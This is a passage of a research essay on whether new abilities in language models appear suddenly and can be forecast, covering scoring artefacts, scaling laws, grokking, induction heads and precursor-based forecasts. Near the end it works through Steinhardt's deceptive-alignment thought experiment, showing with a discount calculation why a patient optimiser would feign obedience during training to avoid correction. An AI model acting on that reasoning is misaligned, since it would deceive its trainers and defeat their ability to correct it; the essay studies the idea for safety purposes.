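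Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose, in image networks where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The choice of score can therefore create a jump by itself, but the experiment doesn't show that it created every jump on Wei's list. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

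The same objection applies to one of Steinhardt's four episodes, few-shot learning, for which his evidence was a rise in BLEU score from 5 to 25. If each word matches independently with probability p, the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four are p, p², p³ and p⁴, and BLEU is p^2.5. Doubling the share of matching words therefore multiplies the score by more than five. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues also show BLEU dropping steeply when the error rate rises slightly. The larger models did translate better, but the curve exaggerates how quickly they improved.

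### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks on which scores still jump when the metric gives partial credit, including modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. It also lists translation from French, which is a weaker example if the partial credit comes from BLEU. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw emergence on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they plotted the probability of the correct answer. Chance in training also affects scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differ only in their random seed but still fall into separate clusters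 under a continuous score.

In the most detailed reply, Du and colleagues plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and gave each copy 12 tests. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of size.

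On eight of the tests, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues think this is because the four tests are harder. The format does not seem to be the reason, because scores improved smoothly on a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's.

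Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous scores, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues explain that this was not progress, because a model can improve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning any more answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one wrong answer scores 2, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have the same cause.

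This is good evidence of a threshold, but the score does not jump there. Its curve bends sharply at 2.2, as the magnetisation curve of Anderson's kind of magnet does at its critical temperature, and the score rises gradually from there. The four tests are also less independent than they look, since one is a translation of another and two are exams of the same type. The continuous scores cover only the exams.

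A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, because a scaling law connects the two. If an ability begins when the loss falls below η, then it begins at a number of parameters proportional to

(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where L∞ and α are the floor and the exponent of the scaling law. With α at 0.075, a mistake of 5 percent in η − L∞ changes the predicted size by a factor of about two. Even a forecaster who knew that a threshold existed would thus have to locate it very precisely. Du and colleagues found 2.2 only by training models past it, and the number applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

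Snell and colleagues accept the arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues but argue that the jump still matters, because the measure people care about in practice may be all-or-nothing. A payment does not arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program may not run if one line is wrong. The same applies to dangerous abilities. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the attack works about once in a thousand attempts. If the model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, the attack works about three times in four.

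Smooth progress in a skill can therefore have sudden practical consequences, and this part of Steinhardt's worry stands even if the "mirage" argument is right. But someone who had measured the separate steps could predict the sudden change, because they would have a quantity that changes steadily to plot, as Fermi's team did.

### Forecasting scores from smaller models

In practice, forecasters have often failed to find such a steady quantity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to experiments in which Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They asked how often a score y follows a simple function of the loss x, such as

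y = a·e^(cx) + b

This is a straight line once the loss has been transformed, so a researcher can fit it on small models and extend it. They sorted the tasks into six categories:

- Predictable: the score follows the line closely.
- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with a great deal of scatter.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear direction.
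- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then rises in an S-shape.

Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, were predictable. Of the other 61 percent, only those in the breakthrough category look like the emergent abilities Wei and colleagues described. Scores can also be hard to predict because they are noisy or show no trend, even when no new ability appears.

The categories also depend on how researchers run the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre and colleagues on ten of the tasks with results from another group. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in the data from Gadre and colleagues, who used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean line in the other group's data. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions appeared to have no trend in the other group's data because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure the loss can also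 change the result. On one question-answering test, models trained on a collection called RedPajama looked better than models trained on ordinary web text when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues describe forecasts of test scores as unreliable "under current practice", and leave open the possibility that better methods will make them reliable. They compare forecasting to training neural networks, which used to be notoriously difficult and is now routine.

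The relationship between loss and ability is much steadier when the training text stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to find out what changes this relationship. Different training text changed it a lot. Model size, training settings and even the choice between two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, made little or no difference. They conclude that two models with similar training loss on the same data will perform about equally well on other tests.

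However, they measured performance by the model's loss on the correct answers, not by the share of questions it answered correctly. The two measures can give very different results. In one of their examples, a Mamba model never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, but its loss on the answers followed the fitted curve as well as it did elsewhere. Du and colleagues measured correct answers and also found that models with equal loss had equal scores, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

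The result shows that two models at the same loss will have matching abilities. Scaling laws can forecast the loss, but this is not enough to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached. That also requires knowing how each test score changes as the loss falls further, and the 39 percent figure shows how often a simple curve fails to describe this change.

Small-scale forecasts sometimes fail because the experiments behind them were careless. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They focused on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how far each training step moves the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations they found a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one.

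Small models need a more thorough search for good training settings than larger ones because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came within a fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations at random therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. The small model will often look worse than it could be, making the curve of performance against size too steep. A proper search is practical, since 1,024 training runs at 34 million parameters take about as much compute as a single run at a billion.

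Even with good settings, it is not safe to extend the curve indefinitely. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely. They ran into this problem when comparing two ways of arranging the layers in a network. The arrangement that did worse in the experiments would eventually do better at larger sizes if each had its own lowest possible loss, but not if they shared one. Better tuning improves only the forecast of training loss, and the step from loss to test scores remains as uncertain as before.

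### Early signs from fine-tuning, and learned forecasts

When every existing model scores at chance on a test, forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They used saved copies of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt, so the ability showed up in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it showed up in even weaker ones.

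They describe each curve as flat down to a certain loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B

They then fit a formula for how E changes with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k·(log D)^α + C

Here A, B, k, α and C are constants that they fit to the results. To predict when a model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four well-known tests, they predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which the ability appeared. In some cases they could do this using models trained with a quarter of the computation that the ability required.

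This method improves on guessing, and it suits safety work because a laboratory can apply it to a dangerous ability before any model has it. But if training computation is growing fivefold a year, a fourfold gap gives only about ten months' warning. Snell and colleagues tested the method on abilities that larger models were already known to have, so their results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The method also requires examples of the task, so someone has to suspect the ability first.

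Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. NeuNeu learned from 9,504 histories of a model's score on a task, taken from 144 training runs. It predicts the scores in the rest of a new run from the scores in the first fifth and the model's probabilities for individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss.

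NeuNeu did about as well on 13 tasks left out of its training, and it also worked for a model with a design that wasn't in its training data. About 90 percent of its advantage over the formula came from learning from past scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities, which an average loss hides. This suggests that some scores are hard to predict because researchers fit the wrong curve to them, not because the information is missing.

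A small average error is less impressive when scores barely change. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the earlier runs would give an error of only 3.9 points, compared with NeuNeu's 2.0. The average error also doesn't show whether NeuNeu can predict a rise after a long flat stretch, which is the case that matters for Steinhardt. NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a run that has already started, covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and has been tried on models of at most 12 billion parameters.

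### What a curve of scores leaves out

These curves are good evidence for novelty in the limited sense that some models can do things that smaller ones in the same family can't do reliably. It is harder to tell from the curves whether the change is abrupt, because the answer depends on the score used, the number of questions and the gaps between the sizes tested. Trends across successive released models are a further problem because developers change much more than size between releases.

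A researcher who searches many curves for sudden jumps will also find some by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (they give a million, which is too many). Zhao recommends checking whether a claimed ability still appears with a different score, different questions and a different prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the network explains it. Few of the abilities in the 2022 survey had gone through all of these checks.

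A low score may also reflect the prompt the researchers used. Chain-of-thought prompting raised large models' scores, which showed that earlier tests had underestimated them. A better prompt can therefore change the model size at which an ability seems to appear.

For Steinhardt's purposes, the most serious limit of test scores is that somebody has to write the test first. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. This was a sensible list of known tasks to watch, but it could not include a kind of deception or a way of evading oversight that no researcher had yet imagined. Researchers also cannot extrapolate a trend for a behaviour that nobody has measured.

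## Controlled experiments on sudden learning

Most curves of test scores compare finished models of very different sizes. Researchers who train small models can save copies throughout a run and study the weights of each copy. They can also repeat the run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Many such experiments follow one model as it trains for longer, so computation increases while the number of parameters stays fixed. These experiments can show whether a sudden improvement in behaviour comes from an equally sudden change inside the network.

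Recent experiments build on two lines of work from 2022 and 2023, one on grokking and one on a mechanism called the induction head.

### Grokking

Grokking was one of Steinhardt's four precedents. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. The best-known table is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. They trained the network on half the table. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network saw no digits and had to infer how each symbol behaves from the equations that contain it.

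One network learned its training examples within 1,000 steps but began to get new ones right only after about 100,000, and it took close to a million to master them. The late rise in accuracy looks like a jump partly because researchers usually plot the training steps on a logarithmic axis. The rise took several times as many steps as the flat stretch before it.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the entries, removing one percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, scores on seen and unseen entries rose together with hardly any delay. For one complicated operation, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table. An observer therefore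 can't tell from a flat curve whether a network is about to succeed or will go on failing.

Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced it in tasks using images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. They trace it to the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit their training data, but only those with weights in a middle range also do well on new data. So a network can fit the training data long before its weights reach that range.

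### Hidden progress before the jump

Power and colleagues had noticed circular patterns in the weights of networks that learned modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circles were for. Steinhardt was one of the authors. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that the finished network adds by rotation:

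1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. Going past a full circle takes care of the wrapping.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

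Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else made it 70 percent better. They then applied similar deletions to copies saved earlier in training. If a network answers its training examples from memory, removing the five frequencies should do little harm, and if it answers them by rotation, it should do a lot. Training fell into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

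- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400: the network learns the training pairs by heart and makes no use of the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400: it relies more and more on rotation, but its loss on both training pairs and new pairs stays flat.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000: it sheds the memorised answers, and its loss on new pairs suddenly falls.

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing one method with another while its ordinary scores showed no sign of the change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the replacement to weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Weight decay favours rotation because it works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their longest runs, so it can't be the only cause of grokking.

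This is strong evidence that a sudden improvement can result from gradual change. But Nanda and colleagues did not forecast the improvement, because they had to analyze the trained network to learn which five frequencies to track. They also say they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would happen.

### Induction heads

The other line of work concerns in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in a passage to predict later text without any change to its weights. Few-shot learning is one form of it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of this ability to a pair of attention heads that complete repeated sequences. Suppose a model has read "plum seven oak plum" and has to predict the next word:

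1. A previous-token head, in an early layer, copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "seven" now also carries the information that "plum" came just before.
2. At the second "plum", a head in a later layer searches for a position that carries "plum" as its previous word, and finds "seven".
3. This later head, the induction head, raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

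The rule works for any words, including combinations that never occurred in training, so researchers test for it with random tokens. A model normally needs at least two layers to implement it, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. For the large models, this was only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. Since the loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction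 heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a small bump there.

The new ability also brought a new kind of mistake. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursley" after the name had appeared several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

After the window, the difference stayed near 0.4 in models of many sizes. The sudden change therefore came with longer training, and by this measure larger models gained no more than smaller ones. The only size threshold was between one layer and two, which the mechanism explains. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the design so that each head could match on the previous token directly. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier.

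*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes two tests of whether a component causes a behaviour. Researchers can remove the component and see whether the behaviour stops, or keep only that component and see whether the behaviour survives. Olsson and colleagues ran the removal test on small models. In those built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. For large models, their only evidence was that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time, in some cases based on just 15 saved copies of the model. They acknowledge that a different change, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both.

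A later experiment shows that a network whose loss has plateaued may already have learned part of its task. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small networks were shown two of five possible labels in the context and had to choose the correct one. They first learned to pick at random between the two, which would give a loss of about 0.69, and stayed there for a while. Then the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

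### A claimed transition in a small language model

Induction heads left a bump in the training loss, but other changes may not show up there. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but the average length of correctly spelled words in the model's output rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. The variety of misspelled words peaked near step 250 of 600 and then collapsed.

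Hong and Hong's main evidence for a phase transition is weaker. They divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. A ratio of 1 would indicate random, independent events, and they read lower values as a sign of order. But a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones. If each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that got steadily better at spelling would therefore produce the reversal that Hong and Hong report.

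The changes in vocabulary are real, but the faster growth in correct words lasted from about step 250 to step 400, a quarter of the run. Hong and Hong also trained only one size of model, so they could not check whether the change becomes sharper in larger models, as transitions in physics do in larger systems.

### Why the last step can be sudden

An induction head helps only once it attends to the right position, and a long passage has many wrong ones. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that three directions of change in the weights account for the head's appearance. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the passage length.

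Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They trained models to predict rows of coloured cells in which each cell depended on only three cells in the row before. With short rows, the models improved smoothly. With longer rows, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged the attention heads towards the three relevant cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps at every length. The models had been able to do the calculation all along, and the delay came from finding the relevant cells.

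Dong (2026) offers another reason in *The Kinetics of Training*. The parts of a mechanism may be of little use until all of them are in place. He tested seven abilities in Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. Disabling one part of a mechanism left a median of 17 percent of the ability, compared with the 50 to 83 percent he would expect if each part contributed its own share. Exact-match scoring is also all-or-nothing, but here the rule is in the network, so choosing a different score doesn't remove it.

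Dong also found a threshold in the share of repeated passages in the training data. He continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. Induction formed in none of the 12 runs with 26 percent repeated passages or less, but in four of the five runs with 28 percent. At 20 percent, it did not form even with eight times as many tokens. For a model six times larger, the threshold fell to about 17 percent. At 22 percent, the larger model would therefore develop induction and the smaller one would not, although the threshold seems to change gradually with size (Dong measured it at only three sizes).

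### The same model with different seeds

If an ability depends on a search through many possibilities, luck should affect whether and when a model finds it. A single run at each size can't show this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment with 200 random seeds at each of several sizes. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

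As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The first successes came before that jump, when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and they formed a separate group from the start. A model may therefore be able to learn something at a size well below the size at which models usually learn it.

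Single training runs can be misleading. Suppose a smaller model learns an ability in 30 percent of runs and a larger one in 70 percent. A laboratory that trains each model once has a 49 percent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like emergence. It has a 9 percent chance of seeing the reverse and a 42 percent chance of seeing no difference. For the same reason, finding no sign of a dangerous ability in one small model doesn't show that models of that size can't have it.

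The same study found split results in models closer to practical ones. The experimenters replaced part of the network in Qwen2.5 language models with random weights, then retrained it 80 times on a mix of news and exam questions from MMLU. With 10 percent exam questions, the version with half a billion parameters either scored near zero or reached at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25 percent or higher. The split did not appear in the final training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across seeds. Much of the difference came from whether a model had relearned the required answer format, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

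In a test of grammar, larger models followed a rule more consistently, but sometimes it was the wrong rule. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for a sentence like "the dog that can bark will sleep". Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent on such sentences and applied neither rule consistently. When six-layer models were trained from different random seeds, most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned to move the first auxiliary.

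Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary language models, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. In one test, the model had to complete a string it had already seen once. All ten seeds passed by the end of training at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous score, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

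They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that had just acquired an ability and imposed them on the copy before it. The earlier copy could then do most of the task, so it had lacked the right attention patterns, while the rest of the network was already ready. However, each test used a single example, and the jump came at different times for different examples of the same task. Performance averaged over many examples would probably rise more smoothly.

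### Forecasting from a precursor

The previous-token head comes before the induction head, so Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested how well it predicts when a model will learn to copy repeated sequences. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before that, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977).

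A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change that was already under way. The first faint signs of copying did not predict when the jump would come (the correlation was −0.03). Monitoring the right part of the network would therefore have given a more useful forecast than extrapolating the trend in behaviour, which would have given none.

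Howe's forecasts were modestly better than a fixed guess. Anyone who had seen these runs could guess step 6,525 for every new run and be wrong by at most about 875 steps. Howe forecast intervals 300 steps wide, and they contained the actual step in all 15 runs he had set aside for testing.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not learn induction, ten because their data contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. He also fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new settings. Its forecasts were right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

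He then looked for cases where the rule fails, and found two. In a language where the previous token was useful for ordinary prediction, previous-token heads formed whether or not the network could learn induction, and all ten networks that were blocked from learning it set off false alarms. Requiring early signs of copying at the same moment removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. The lead of 975 steps also wasn't fixed, since it more than doubled when he halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

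A ratio worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe tested a forecast range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step on five new runs. If the alarm went off at step 10,000, for example, the ability was forecast to appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. In all five runs, it appeared within the forecast range.

Howe published his predictions before each stage and reports the ones that failed. He had expected previous-token heads to form even when the training data had no repetition, but they did not. He had also expected the precursor to rank the runs better than the loss did, but the two did equally well. In separate experiments on grokking, a measure that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed when he tried to confirm it, because it was mainly detecting his own changes to the training. This openness makes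 the successes more credible, but they remain one author's results on one ability in very small networks.

Dong made a similar forecast for public models. From five Pythia models, he estimated that induction appears 1.241 times as far into training as its precursor, and he used this ratio to predict when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5 percent. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because Pythia has no saved copies between steps 512 and 1,000, and Howe found that induction appeared in that gap in all five of the Pythia models he examined. Dong had to estimate the exact timing by interpolation, and a single guess for every model would also have come fairly close. OLMo-1B, a model from another family, provides better evidence because it gave almost the same ratio, 1.244.

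Dong's result is compatible with the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that timing depends randomly on the seed, although he presents it as a counterexample. In Howe's 30 runs, the seed changed when the jump happened, so nobody could have predicted the timing from the model's size and training data alone. But an observer could predict it during the run from the precursor. A change can therefore be abrupt and still predictable, as the appearance of induction is. The change inside Nanda's network was gradual, but nobody could use it to make a forecast because they did not yet know what to measure.

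### From small models to frontier models

A single well-understood small network can disprove the general claim that sudden behaviour must come from a sudden internal change, or that nobody can predict it. These experiments can't show how often warning signs precede new abilities in large models, because that would require a representative sample of abilities. Researchers chose induction and modular addition because their mechanisms are simple enough to find.

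Induction carries over to larger models. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability in three public families of language models. In one, OLMo-2, the head was present after a billion tokens of training but the ability was not. Grokking is less likely to be a good guide to frontier models, because the delay before generalization shrinks or disappears when data is plentiful.

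The abilities that worry safety researchers are also much more complex than copying a sequence. Baherwani and colleagues point out that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that their tasks were simple. None of these experiments covers the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, so they don't show whether abilities learned at that stage have any precursors.

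Even a known precursor might give little warning. If Howe's ratio held in a large training run and an ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would go off on about day 51. The laboratory would also need to know how often the alarm is false, which is hard to measure because it usually trains only one model of that size. Howe suggests training extra models on data stripped of whatever the ability requires. This takes little compute for small networks, but thresholds he fitted to one kind of grokking task failed on another, so a laboratory would have to measure the false-alarm rate again whenever it changed its training recipe.

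## Predicting new behaviour by thought experiment

Researchers can track a test score or a precursor only after someone has decided what to look for. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) argued that reasoning about imagined systems can suggest what to look for before any real system shows it.

### Three anchors

An anchor, in Steinhardt's sense, is a class of things similar enough to future systems to support predictions about them. Current machine-learning systems are the obvious anchor, and he thinks they are a good place to start, but they don't show what will emerge later. Humans are another anchor: a forecaster can list what people do well and current systems do badly, and expect later systems to learn to do them well. This method doesn't predict when that will happen, and forecasters who use it may be tempted to treat networks as people, which Steinhardt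 thinks has a mixed record at best.

Steinhardt's third anchor is the ideal optimiser, an imagined system that always takes the action that best serves its objective. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an example. Predictions made this way often seem odd because they contradict experience with current systems and lack the intuitive appeal of comparisons with people. Steinhardt thinks this makes them useful, since an anchor that always agreed with the others would add nothing.

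Other thought experiments can also serve as anchors. He particularly likes one about a digital assistant that works for long periods and learns mostly from what it reads on the job, without changes to its weights. Training would then have less control over its behaviour, and more control would come from any drives it already had, such as a tendency to gather information. The shift could happen quickly, because learning from context is much faster than training.

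Steinhardt has several doubts about the method. An ideal optimiser has none of the particular features of neural networks. He finds some of these features reassuring, such as their tendency to generalise in natural ways and researchers' ability to inspect their internal representations, so he thinks people who rely on this anchor are too pessimistic. Early thought experiments also imagined a single AI far ahead of every other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. More recent ones give systems clear-cut "goals" and "objectives" that may match nothing inside a real network. He thinks thought experiments can identify a problem but are bad at providing the details an engineer needs to solve it.

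In *Anchor Weights for ML* he weighted each anchor by how much he trusted it. Current systems get 4, complex systems (a broad class that includes brains, economies and ecosystems) get 3, and thought experiments get 2. Humans get only 0.3, because they are a single example. He considers it indefensible to weight current systems five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse. As a rule of thumb, if one of his three main anchors suggests a hypothesis and he finds no strong reason to reject it after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30 percent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

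A reader replied that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but thought the numbers would reveal hidden ones.

Another reader, responding to the original forecast, raised the more serious objection that Steinhardt had given no example of the Philosophy outlook predicting anything better than the Engineering outlook. All his evidence for qualitative changes came from engineering, and at most it showed that such changes are hard to predict. Steinhardt answered that he did not think either outlook superior and wanted forecasters to give substantial weight to both. This makes his claim more modest, but it does not show that the Philosophy outlook has predicted anything well. He points out that successful forecasters usually average over many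 ways of seeing a problem. That helps only if each way carries some information, and the reader had asked him to show that the Philosophy outlook does.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Steinhardt's most detailed thought experiment is about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training will not change it. He assumes a perfect optimiser whose own objective differs from the one its trainers reward. Each time it acts, training adjusts it towards whatever earns more reward.

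A small example shows when good behaviour would pay. Suppose the system gains one point, by its own standard, in every round in which it acts as it prefers, and nothing in other rounds. Training lasts 100 rounds and deployment goes on indefinitely. If the system acts as it prefers from the start, training changes its behaviour after ten rounds and it gains nothing more. If it does what the trainers want for all 100 rounds, training has no reason to change it, and it can do as it prefers from then on. Let γ be the value it puts on a point in the next round compared with a point now. The total values of acting as it prefers at once and of waiting are

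(1 − γ^10) / (1 − γ) and γ^100 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, acting at once is worth 6.5 and waiting is worth almost nothing. With γ at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 36.6. A sufficiently patient optimiser would therefore look perfectly obedient until its developers deployed it.

Steinhardt at first thought this was crazy. When he asked himself why, he realised he was relying on the fact that the systems he knew planned badly and understood little about their own training. But planning and knowing how they are trained would help systems with many tasks, so both abilities could emerge with scale, and he stopped trusting that part of his intuition.

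Another doubt is that a system that really wants what its trainers want would do just as well in training, so the argument can't show which of the two training would produce. A description of what the trainers reward is also simpler than a plan for getting it, and networks usually learn simpler things sooner, so a system might understand its intended goal well before it could scheme against it. Finally, detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. Steinhardt concluded that the story would probably not come true as written, but that something similar might. The thought experiment made him more interested in supervising how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers.

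This is a reasonable use of a thought experiment, but it also shows how hard thought experiments are to test. A forecaster can hardly be wrong if any failure that roughly resembles the story counts as confirming it.

### Two rules for guessing what will emerge

In 2023 Steinhardt proposed two rules that give more definite predictions. The first is that if an ability would lower the training loss, it will probably appear in later models, even if current ones show little of it. The second is that as models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

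The rule about loss fits several known cases, including few-shot learning and arithmetic, both of which help a model predict text. Steinhardt adds that such abilities aren't guaranteed to appear. The loss may stop falling before they are needed to lower it further, other abilities may lower it just as well, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't carry out every calculation in one pass.

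The rule also sets no threshold for how much an ability has to lower the loss. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers in a single step would improve a model's predictions on any page that contains such a product, but very few pages do. A forecaster who applied the rule to every imaginable ability would get a very long list of predicted abilities, with no indication of when each would appear.

Chain-of-thought prompting is Steinhardt's main example of the rule about heuristics. Answering directly is the simple heuristic, and writing out the steps is the complex one. Small models do worse when they write out the steps, and large models do better. He argues that a small model can't keep a long chain of reasoning correct, so its own mistakes lead it to worse answers.

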